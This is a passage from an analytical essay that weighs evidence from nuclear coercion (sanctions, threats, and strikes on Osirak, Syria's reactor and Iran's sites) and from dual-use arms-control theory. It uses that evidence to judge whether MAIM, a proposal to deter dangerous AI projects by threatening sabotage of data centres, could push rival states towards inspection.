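The "path" is their explanation of when such threats work. In a selection case, both governments know from the start that the dispute could turn nuclear. Governments unwilling to run that risk give way early, so those that remain are about equally determined. The size of each arsenal has already influenced who stayed in, so it no longer predicts who will yield. New information about how much each side cares can still change the outcome, and a government can provide it by accepting a loss or doing something dangerous.

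In a surprise case, the target entered the dispute without expecting a nuclear threat. Japan did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought he could place missiles in Cuba undetected, so he gave little weight to the risk of a nuclear confrontation. When the threat comes, the target has to consider the other side's arsenal for the first time, so a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger.

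The theory is plausible, but ten threats are too few to test it properly, and the success rate changes with small decisions about which cases to include. Japan surrendered after the United States had dropped atomic bombs on it, and *Standoffs* would exclude the case because the two countries were already at war. Without Japan, the rate is two in nine, or 22 per cent. Downes and Glaser concede that two threats on their list, the American ones of October 1969 and 1973, barely qualify. Dropping those two and keeping Japan raises the rate to three in eight, or 38 per cent.

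The two studies also score some of the same events differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann record the British and French withdrawal from Suez as a Soviet success, but Downes and Glaser record a failure because they think the two countries left for other reasons. Downes and Glaser record the 1969 border talks as a success, while Sechser and Fuhrmann record a failure under their main definition because fighting preceded China's compliance. Downes and Glaser say they are studying the conditions for success and not its probability, so their 30 per cent is best not read as an estimate of how likely success is.

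Their distinction bears on MAIM, whose advocates want every state to know about the threat of sabotage in advance. That would give cautious governments a chance to hold back, as Miller's dependent states apparently did. But a government that went ahead anyway would already have considered the threat, so repeating it would probably not change its mind.

### Why a stronger threat can weaken the promise

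A threat can also fail when the target fully believes it but lacks assurance that complying will prevent the punishment, because a government that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in.

Let p be the chance that the target suffers the threatened harm if it refuses, and q the chance that it suffers the same harm after complying. Let H be the size of the harm and V the value of what the target has to give up. Complying makes sense for the target when

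(p − q) × H > V.

The pressure on the target comes from the difference between p and q. Suppose H is 100, V is 45, p is 0.6 and q is 0.1. Then (p − q)H is 50, which is more than V, so the target complies. The challenger then moves forces to the border, and its politicians call for regime change. Refusal looks more dangerous, so p rises to 0.9. But the target now suspects that the challenger wants it gone whether or not it complies, so q rises to 0.5. (p − q)H falls to 40, which is less than V, and the target refuses even though the threat has become more believable.

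Not every stronger threat has this effect. If the harm grew from 100 to 150 and the two chances stayed at 0.6 and 0.1, the left side would rise to 75. A step that makes punishment for refusal more likely weakens the promise when it also makes punishment after compliance more likely. Compliance itself can also raise q, because a state that gives up a weapon is easier to attack.

Petrovics (2021) argues in *The Right Tool for the Job* that the target of coercion learns that the sender is willing to inflict pain to get its way. A government that draws this conclusion will value a nuclear deterrent more highly. Sanctions that make a nuclear programme more expensive can therefore also make it more attractive.

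Libya's disarmament is hard to reconcile with the claim that strong threats undermine promises. Libya renounced its nuclear programme in December 2003, only months after American troops had overthrown the government of Iraq. Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan leader, had good reason to take American force seriously, but also to doubt that disarmament would satisfy Washington. He still gave up the programme, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Washington then lifted most of its sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) lists Libya among the countries where multilateral sanctions, paired with diplomacy and incentives, advanced American security goals.

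So the promise was believable enough in 2003. NATO helped overthrow Gaddafi eight years later because he attacked an uprising, not because of anything in the nuclear bargain, and Libya had been so far from a working weapon that it might not have had one by then even without the bargain. Still, the next government that considers such a bargain will notice that a promise to end one kind of pressure did not protect Gaddafi from another.

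The 2015 Iran deal collapsed in a different way. Iran agreed to it under severe sanctions, so their severity did not stop it from believing the offer of relief. Miller credits sanctions with much of the result but acknowledges that inducements mattered too. Davenport (2025), who directs nonproliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, notes in a review of *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* that the relief brought smaller economic benefits than Iran had expected. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal even though Iran was complying. Davenport writes that this eroded the credibility of any offer to lift sanctions.

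Iran itself later broke the deal's limits. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany activated the "snapback", a clause that let a party to the deal restore the earlier United Nations sanctions if Iran failed to comply. According to Edriss Abadi's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2026), this reinstated every UN sanction the deal had lifted.

The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran because a new president opposed his predecessor's deal. Elizabeth Saunders, who introduced the roundtable on Miller's book, treats this as part of a wider problem of party politics in arms control. The strength of American sanctions also made leaving easier. The United States could damage Iran's economy again without anyone else's help, so its partners' objections could not hold it to the agreement. A state able to disable a rival's data centres whenever it liked would find it just as hard to make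 a believable promise to leave compliant projects alone.

In the 1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. The promise of sanctions relief to Iran, by contrast, rested on an agreement that, as Edriss Abadi notes, was not legally binding. A coercing government can try to bind itself to its promises as well as its threats, but here Washington had done much more to bind itself to the threat.

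Libya and Iran support the view that assurance matters, and Iran shows that a powerful state can break its word with little consequence to itself. But both governments agreed to a bargain under heavy pressure, so neither case shows that a stronger threat made the target doubt the promise when it was deciding. Governments that refused because they expected punishment anyway would be better evidence. Taiwan may have been one for a while, if Macdonald's suggestion is right.

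### Sanctions alone, and sanctions with inducements

If the target needs a reason to expect that it will benefit from complying, it seems sensible to offer something besides an end to punishment. *Preventing Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Wallensteen and Bekaj, 2025), a policy brief by two researchers connected with Uppsala University in Sweden, argues for this. It holds that sanctions alone rarely achieve their purpose and can strengthen a government's resolve by letting it blame foreign hostility. Bekaj's October 2025 article, *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, puts the success rate at around 20 to 30 per cent, about the same as for sanctions in other policy areas.

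Bekaj counts a case as a success if a state under major nuclear-related sanctions voluntarily gave up its weapons programme. He finds two, Libya and South Africa. He calls Iran ambiguous and says Iraq and Syria stopped only after military intervention. Two successes in these five cases would be a rate of 40 per cent. A rate of 20 to 30 per cent would require seven to ten cases, so he must be counting other failures, perhaps including North Korea and Pakistan, that his article does not list.

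South Africa shows how much such a count depends on the dates chosen. Miller scores the sanctions against it from 1975 to 1982 as a failure, since the programme continued. South Africa later built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991, so someone looking at the whole period could call sanctions a success. But by then the Cold War was ending, South African troops had left Angola, and the government was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. Most of the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. It is hard to know how much each of these factors contributed to the decision to disarm.

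Accounts of Iraq also conflict. In Miller's account it backed down after sanctions, while Bekaj attributes the end of its programme to military force. Alexander (2012), in a master's thesis, studied South Africa, Libya and Iraq and concluded that sanctions are a useful tool against proliferation. Bekaj includes the same three countries among five cases cited in support of a much more pessimistic view.

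The phrase "sanctions alone" also doesn't clearly fit either of Bekaj's successes, Libya and South Africa. Fourth Freedom Forum credits a combination of sanctions, diplomacy and incentives in both cases. If that is correct, the success rate for sanctions without incentives could be lower than 20 per cent. Bekaj gives no comparable rate for sanctions with incentives, so readers can't judge how much the incentives add. Like Miller's 14 per cent, his figure also omits governments that never started a nuclear weapons programme.

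His case for inducements therefore rests more on reasoning and examples than on the percentage. He would offer diplomatic recognition, aid, trade and security guarantees in exchange for verifiable disarmament steps. He expects such offers to strengthen people inside the target state who would gain from cooperation, whereas punishment lets the government rally the public against foreigners. He also draws on the older idea that one side can reduce tension by making a small concession and waiting for the other to match it. His main example is the 2015 deal with Iran, which produced real limits but later had problems with assurance.

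Davenport's review also describes the case of West Germany, which signed the NPT in 1969. In a chapter of the reviewed book, Dogukan Cansin Karakus attributes that decision partly to a mix of American punishments and rewards. In another chapter, George Lopez argues that sanctions that change a state's behaviour usually do so within the first two and a half years. He also finds that very harsh measures against whole sectors, such as banking, more often make the target harden its resistance.

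Inducements have to meet a test of credibility as well. Andrew Coe argues in the roundtable that they mirror sanctions, since sanctions make it worse to continue a programme and inducements make it better to stop. American offers failed with France and Pakistan, he suggests, because both expected to receive the benefits whatever they did. In terms of the earlier formula, let R be the value of the reward, r the chance of receiving it after complying and s the chance of receiving it after refusing. The target complies when

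(p − q) × H + (r − s) × R > V.

A generous offer adds nothing if r and s are equal. On Coe's reading, s was high for France and Pakistan. Since 2018, Iran has had reason to expect a low r. Miller accepts that inducements can be useful and thinks a larger one, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked with Pakistan.

Petrovics offers the broadest statistical comparison of the two approaches. She studied states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012 and the policies other states used on them. Unlike most earlier work, her study examines both whether a programme shrank, even by a small step, and whether it sped up. She finds that lasting commitments to cooperation did most to encourage states to cut back, while coercive policies carried the greatest risk of making them accelerate. Her findings are compatible with Miller's claim that the prospect of sanctions kept states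 from starting programmes, because all the states she studied had already begun.

She reports that the results hold after she allows for other influences on proliferation. But governments are more likely to offer lasting cooperation to a state they think they can win over, and to coerce one that has already rejected their offers. Some of the advantage she finds for cooperation may therefore reflect which states received it.

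## What attacks on nuclear sites did to programmes and to negotiations

Unlike sanctions or threats, an attack destroys part of a nuclear programme before its owner decides whether to rebuild, hide or negotiate. MAIM's advocates make claims about both the damage and the owner's response, since they expect sabotage to be able to stop a dangerous AI project and the risk of sabotage to push rivals towards inspection.

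### Which programmes states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Serious consideration required more than casual talk. For example, a leader might have authorised a strike that never took place, a government might have asked another for help with one, or ministers might have argued for one in private.

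Attacks on nuclear sites are rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts "more than a dozen" since 1941. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway with commandos, bombers and saboteurs. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991, and Israel destroyed one reactor in Iraq and another in Syria. Other attacks were planned or proposed but not carried out. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked Washington to help it attack a South African plant.

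Three factors made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely: the two states had fought before, the state that might get the bomb was highly authoritarian, and their foreign policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann and Kreps treat all three as signs of how threatened the attacker felt. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code for the result on earlier fighting and got the published estimate. This confirms the calculation, but not the judgements about which plans were serious.

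Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation held states back, but such concerns did figure in some individual decisions. In his survey, Fuhrmann cites the expected military consequences as one reason the United States did not bomb North Korea. Indian officials worried about condemnation if India attacked Kahuta. In 2007 President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback". With so few cases, a concern can decide several of them without showing up in a statistical model, so it would be rash to rule out fear of retaliation as a restraint on Washington or Beijing.

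The statistical study also covers only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann lists a few plans to attack states that did. Some prominent Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese sites in 1969, and Libya looked for partners to attack Dimona in 1981, but none of these attacks took place. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 war and missed. The United States and China have all three risk factors, since they fought in Korea, China is authoritarian and their interests conflict. But these cases provide almost no evidence about attacking a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

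### How much delay the attacks caused

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. Peacetime attacks delayed it modestly. Wartime attacks delayed it less, because they often missed or because the attacker did not know where the important sites were. British commandos failed in their first attempt on the Norwegian plant in 1942, and when the Allies dropped hundreds of bombs on it a year later, it lost only a few months' production. In 1991 American aircraft badly damaged some Iraqi sites but left others untouched because the United States did not know they existed.

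The finding about peacetime strikes rests on only two cases, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. These are the only peacetime strikes since 1941 that Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They evidently did not count the American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which came after the Gulf War but arose from it. If the 1981 raid did not cause a delay, only the Syrian raid supports the finding.

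Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that successful attacks came well before the target was close to a weapon. Attacks that early are hardest to justify in international law, because no threat is imminent. Advocates of MAIM would draw the red line at an intelligence recursion, which comes late in development. Waiting until then would make the danger clearer to other governments, but if the nuclear pattern holds, sabotage would achieve less. The pattern may not hold, because a recursion needs its data centres to keep running, whereas a state close to a bomb can hide the material it has already made.

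### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, governments condemned the raid almost unanimously, but it soon came to be seen as proof that force could stop a weapons programme with few bad consequences. More recently, opinion has begun to move away from that view.

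The argument for the raid on Osirak is that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991, and might have had one if the reactor had survived. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, tests this argument by asking how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, and that minimum assumes an advanced design that Iraq may not have been able to build. The estimates he collected of the reactor's annual output differ by a factor of eight.

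| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| American Central Intelligence Agency | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Even the longest of these times is well short of the ten years between the raid and the Gulf War, so low output alone would not have kept Iraq from having enough plutonium by then. Reiter argues that outsiders would probably have stopped Iraq from collecting it. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and IAEA inspectors visited it. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used much more fuel than research required, and France could have cut off the supply. Reiter thinks that even with the plutonium, Iraq would probably not have had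 a working bomb until some years after the Gulf War. By 1991 its scientists had not fully solved other problems, such as designing the explosives that set off a bomb and making the weapon small enough for a plane or missile.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein freed a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and set him to work on a secret weapons programme, which grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, and the Soviet intelligence service taught it to disguise and disperse its plants. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, also sees no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq and thinks it may have sped it up.

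The programme might have expanded without the raid, so its growth does not prove that the raid caused it. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which was reason enough to want a bomb. By Reiter's own account, Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build one.

Reiter responds to the best argument on the other side, Jeremy Tamsett's claim that the raid closed the easier route to a bomb. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, and it still could not do so on a useful scale when war began in 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. He adds that Iraq was making progress with enrichment. By August 1990 it had a working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, which Jafar expected to produce enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

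The two accounts also disagree about how the raid affected foreign suppliers. Fuhrmann and Kreps count France's refusal to rebuild the reactor as an indirect benefit of the raid, which they think made suppliers warier of Iraq. Reiter thinks France might have tightened its terms anyway, because François Mitterrand, who was stricter about nuclear exports than earlier French leaders, had become president a month before the raid.

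Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts part of each argument. Using new Iraqi sources, she concludes that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme but forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. The Duelfer Report, the American inquiry into Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, supports her finding about secrecy. It says that the loss of the reactor compelled Iraq to pursue "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program", in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

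Much of this dispute is about whether Iraq had a weapons programme before June 1981. If it did, as Saddam's order suggests, the raid closed one route to a bomb and pushed Iraq towards another. If Osirak was only a way to gain expertise, as Braut-Hegghammer argues, the raid gave Iraq a reason to start one. On either account, Iraq was still trying to build a bomb until the Gulf War, and the raid's planners could not have counted on Iraq invading Kuwait. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* treats the raid as an example of a "preventive war paradox", in which an operation succeeds militarily but makes the attacker less secure in the long run.

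The raid damaged the case for accepting inspection, whatever its effect on Iraq's programme. Osirak was under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspection and accounting, and the agency's director general called the raid an attack on those safeguards too. In the earlier formula, q was the chance that a target suffers harm even after complying. Saddam's compliance was imperfect, but other governments could see that inspection had not protected his reactor, and they had reason to raise their estimate of q. The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* argues more broadly that governments have weakened both IAEA safeguards and the NPT by tacitly accepting such attacks.

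### Syria, 2007

Israel's other peacetime raid is a better example of success. In September 2007 its aircraft bombed a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet started up. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more. Few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria is not known to have built another reactor.

In the 2011 International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests why the results of such attacks vary. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding suppliers. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have a greater stake in doing so, so an attack may even speed up its programme. She expects mixed results for states in between.

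This helps to explain Syria, but not why Iraq behaved so differently. Fuhrmann points out that both countries had a single crucial facility when Israel attacked and that neither was about to build a weapon. Iraq probably had more money and expertise, and the war with Iran gave it a motive. Publicity may also have mattered. Israel announced its 1981 raid on Iraq at once, but it did not acknowledge its 2007 raid on Syria until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, therefore had less public humiliation to avenge. Civil war broke out there in 2011, so nobody can know whether he would have tried again.

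If staying silent about an attack did help, states following MAIM could not easily do the same, because an attack loses much of its value as a warning if the attacker never admits to it.

### Force that led to inspection

Force has sometimes brought inspectors in. As a condition of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations imposed much more intrusive inspections on Iraq than Osirak had undergone. When Iraq obstructed them in January 1993, the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah. According to Fuhrmann, this significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods. But Iraq had lost a war, whereas two undefeated great powers would have to accept a limit on AI voluntarily.

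North Korea in 1994 is closer to what MAIM's advocates have in mind, because the United States considered an attack but did not carry it out. The IAEA had found irregularities at North Korean plants, and North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. William Perry, the American secretary of defence, later wrote that the United States had been prepared to risk war to stop the programme. The two governments then signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea stayed in the NPT and the United States and its allies promised it power reactors.

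The danger of war may have helped produce the agreement, which would support the view that limits can follow threats. The promised reactors may also have helped, and Braut-Hegghammer cites the case as evidence that engagement works better than isolation. Pressure and reward came together, as they did with South Korea, and the agreement did not last.

### Iran as a test of the older findings

In January 2012, when Israeli and American politicians were openly discussing an attack on Iran, Fuhrmann and Kreps used their data to assess the prospect. They thought a strike less likely than press coverage implied, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. They also expected a strike to achieve little, because Iran had spread its programme over several sites and might well have secret ones too. Iran also depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq or Syria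 had, and it had enough skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly.

Neither Israel nor the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for the next 13 years. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran and the United States joined in. During the 12-day war, they struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordo and the nuclear centre at Isfahan. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

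These events do not refute the judgement about likelihood, which was a statement of probability about the 2012 crisis. The condition behind it changed when Israel and Iran attacked each other's territory directly in April and October 2024. A supporter of the theory can reasonably say that Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites soon after the missing condition appeared, but this would be more convincing if someone had made the prediction in 2024, before the bombing.

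Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran to be able to replace what it lost "in relatively short order". La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025. The forecast therefore looks too pessimistic about what force could achieve, at least for the known sites.

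The evidence better supports the concern about hidden sites. Shortly before the June 2025 war, Iran told the IAEA about an additional enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency has never inspected it and, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

The lack of rebuilding in Iran is weak evidence that it has given up, because Iraq left Osirak in ruins after 1981 while pursuing enrichment at other sites. Iran's ruins would also be untouched if it were waiting for the war to end or working somewhere else. Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that an attack on a country as advanced as Iran could speed it towards a bomb. Grossi's statement does not settle whether that has happened, because a faster programme would probably not be at the sites the attackers had already found.

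It is also unclear how far the 2025 strikes alone explain the inactivity, because sources differ on what the attackers hit in 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune says they struck Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan again. Hürriyet Daily News says nuclear facilities were among the targets but does not name them. ICIP, a peace research institute in Barcelona, says they "apparently" struck the same sites again and that the power plant at Bushehr was also a target. JNS mentions only the strikes of June 2025. The passage that Hürriyet Daily News quotes from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 mentions military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities but does not specify which war they were part of. The attackers probably struck some nuclear sites again in 2026, but it is unclear which ones and how much damage they did.

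### Inspections and talks after the strikes

Before June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A weapon needs about 90 per cent, and the agency estimates that this stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been to the bombed sites since June 2025. They visited Bushehr in September 2026, but the agency cannot say where the 60 per cent material is or confirm that Iran has not diverted any of it. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, for failing to meet its reporting obligations.

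Iran blames American threats for the halt in inspections. In a letter that the IAEA passed to its member states in November 2026, Iran complained that the American president had repeatedly and publicly threatened to attack its nuclear facilities again, and said that inspections would not resume until the "root causes" were dealt with. On 15 November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that Iran would give no access until its conditions were met and the war was over for good.

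Gharibabadi also suggested that the real purpose of an inspection would be to find out how well American weapons had worked. He has an obvious motive for saying so, but an inspector's record of what survived at a bombed site could help an attacker plan the next attack. The same would be true of a data centre, so a government that has just suffered sabotage may be less willing than before to let inspectors in.

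Within days of the first strikes in June 2025, members of Iran's parliament were preparing a bill to leave the NPT. The country does not seem to have left, since its foreign ministry was still claiming on 9 November 2026 that Iran was meeting its obligations to the IAEA.

Israel's attack on Iran on 13 June 2025 also disrupted negotiations. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet in Oman two days later, but the meeting did not take place. By mid-November 2026 President Donald Trump was calling the war "effectively over" militarily and said he still wanted a long-term solution to Iran's nuclear programme. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said economic pressure had made further military action unnecessary. Iran's foreign minister was due to visit Oman on 17 November. The IAEA proposed a gradual return of inspectors, which it hoped would build confidence for a wider agreement.

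### Whether force blocked an agreement or bought time

Critics of the strikes can point out that before June 2025 the IAEA could estimate Iran's stockpile and negotiators were meeting. Seventeen months later, the agency had lost track of the most dangerous material, and Iran was citing the threat of attack as its reason for refusing access. But there was no working agreement to preserve. The United States had left the 2015 deal, and Iran was already enriching uranium far beyond the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. The talks might have failed even if Israel had not attacked.

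Defenders of the strikes can point to damaged plants that Iran has not repaired. The damage is a real gain if those plants were what Iran most needed to build a bomb. It matters less if Iran still has the 60 per cent uranium and a hidden place to enrich it further, because most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent. Braut-Hegghammer's objection also applies: an attack can delay a programme, but someone has to use the delay to address the reasons the target might want a weapon.

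Both readings can be true, because one concerns delay and the other concerns agreement. A simple calculation shows how they combine. Let T be the number of years before a programme produces a weapon, and a the chance in any one year that the two sides reach an agreement. If that chance stays the same from year to year, the chance of an agreement before the weapon exists is

1 − (1 − a)ᵀ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 3 years and a, the yearly chance of an agreement, is 20 per cent. The chance of an agreement in time is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. An attack adds three years to T but makes the target so distrustful that the yearly chance falls to 10 per cent. The chance of an agreement in time is now 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent, so the attack has not improved it. If the attack had added five years, the chance would have risen to 57 per cent. The attack would break even with a delay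 of about 3.4 years. If it ruled out agreement altogether, no delay would be long enough to make up for that.

The evidence from Iran so far does not give a good estimate of how long the attacks delayed the programme or how much they reduced the chance of an agreement. The length of the delay depends on where the uranium is, and the effect on an agreement is hard to measure because a second war began only eight months after the first. Tehran says it refuses inspectors because of the threats against it, but this may be partly a bargaining position. The best test would be what Iran did if the threats stopped. Letting inspectors back in would support its explanation, but if it set new conditions instead, the threats probably mattered less than it says.

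## How civilian use and private ownership change coercion

Civilian use and private ownership could each change how a government responds to a threat, so each may be an effect modifier. The inspectors Iran has kept out since June 2025 want to see a few plants that handle uranium, and a visit to Natanz would tell them little about Iranian banks, hospitals or car factories. A large AI data centre, however, may serve banks, hospitals and car factories, perhaps along with the armed forces, and a company usually owns it.

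Under the earlier condition, a target complies when (p − q) × H > V, where p and q are the chances of harm after refusing and after complying, H is the size of the harm, and V is the value of what the target gives up. Civilian use changes H and V, and it can also narrow the gap between p and q. Private ownership matters mainly after a government has decided to comply, because its companies then have to obey.

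### Two scales for dual-use technology

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two scales. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. States need closer inspection to catch cheating when distinguishability is low. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors looking for cheating also learn secrets such as how other weapons work or how a company makes its products.

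They applied the scales to 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to drones. Several technologies changed position over time, which gave 29 episodes to compare. Counting the episodes in which states reached at least some agreement, however narrow, gives this pattern:

| Military use easy to distinguish? | Integration | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites |
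| Yes | High | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| No | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
| No | High | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Its only agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system. The perfect score for the 16 distinguishable and integrated technologies slightly overstates the support for the theory, because in three of those episodes the victors of a war imposed the limits.

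The best evidence comes from rockets and satellites, which changed in opposite ways at about the same time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviets launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres, while missiles sat in underground silos. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits on missiles.

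Satellites and spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons during the same decade. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the 1978 and 1979 talks on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. Hostility alone can't explain why the talks failed, because they had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan worsened relations, and the same governments signed a treaty on missiles in June 1979.

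This precedent casts doubt on the claim that MAIM would lead rivals to accept inspection. The superpowers already had a reason to limit anti-satellite weapons, but that reason was not enough, because inspections that could have verified compliance would have exposed too much other information.

The theory is weaker on mixed cases. Vaynman and Volpe give biological weapons after 1953 and chemical weapons the same scores, rating both as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, little used by armed forces, and widely used in industry. Yet they put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the more hopeful group. They justify placing chemical weapons there by their narrow military role, but they score biological weapons just as low on military use. The placements happen to match the results, since the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological one has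 none. The theory does not really predict the result for a technology with these scores.

### Where nuclear technology and frontier AI fall

Vaynman and Volpe divide distinguishability into four attributes and integration into two. They score nuclear technology on these attributes but offer only a forecast for AI. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies their framework to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey works at OpenAI, a frontier AI developer.

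| Attribute | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | The same plants can make fuel for reactors and for bombs | The same chips and data centres serve both uses |
| Development | Civilian and military paths overlap until the final stage | Both uses can share the costly first stage of training |
| Deployment | A weapons programme can look like a peaceful one | Software looks alike, but weapons that carry it are easier to recognise |
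| Speed of conversion | Faster as a state accumulates material | Fast, because adapting a trained model is fairly cheap |
| Range of uses | Narrow: mainly deterrence and electricity | Wide in the economy, growing in the military |
| Cost of each further use | High | Low once a company has trained the model |

Nuclear technology and AI are similar in the first four rows of the table and differ in the last two. Both are dual use, so that property is not a reason to dismiss the nuclear comparison. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so a state can open its reactors to inspectors without exposing much else.

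West Germany's behaviour during the NPT negotiations fits this account. In 1967 its officials worried that Moscow would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how. They raised no concern about secrets outside the civilian nuclear programme, and they saw an advantage in Moscow confirming that they were not building a bomb, because that would give Moscow less reason to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and in 2023 they called the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Their method gives some reason for caution about that prediction, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and AI resembles electricity at least as much as it resembles a torpedo. They say states gain little from jointly restraining such technologies and so rarely try. States would gain more from limiting superintelligence if both sides feared the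 same disaster. None of the 29 episodes involves a general-purpose technology that governments thought might be catastrophic, so the overlap condition fails for the most important case.

It is also uncertain how deeply frontier AI has become part of military work. Hickey proposes measuring this by comparing a percentage gain in civilian capability with the military gain it produces. In 2024 he judged the ratio of military to civilian gain to be low, because models were too unreliable for many military tasks. That judgement is old and needs updating. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues on separate grounds that states can build dangerous military systems with specialised models and widely available hardware. If this is right, a state could accept a limit on the largest models and keep much of its military AI. Frontier AI would then have the same mixed scores as chemical weapons,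 which states managed to limit, but also as biological weapons.

### What complying would cost

The NPT prohibits most of its members from building nuclear weapons but lets them produce enriched uranium and plutonium under inspection. A government could therefore comply and keep its nuclear power stations. Complying with a limit on AI might cost more, depending on how much ordinary business the limit stops and how much companies have already spent on AI.

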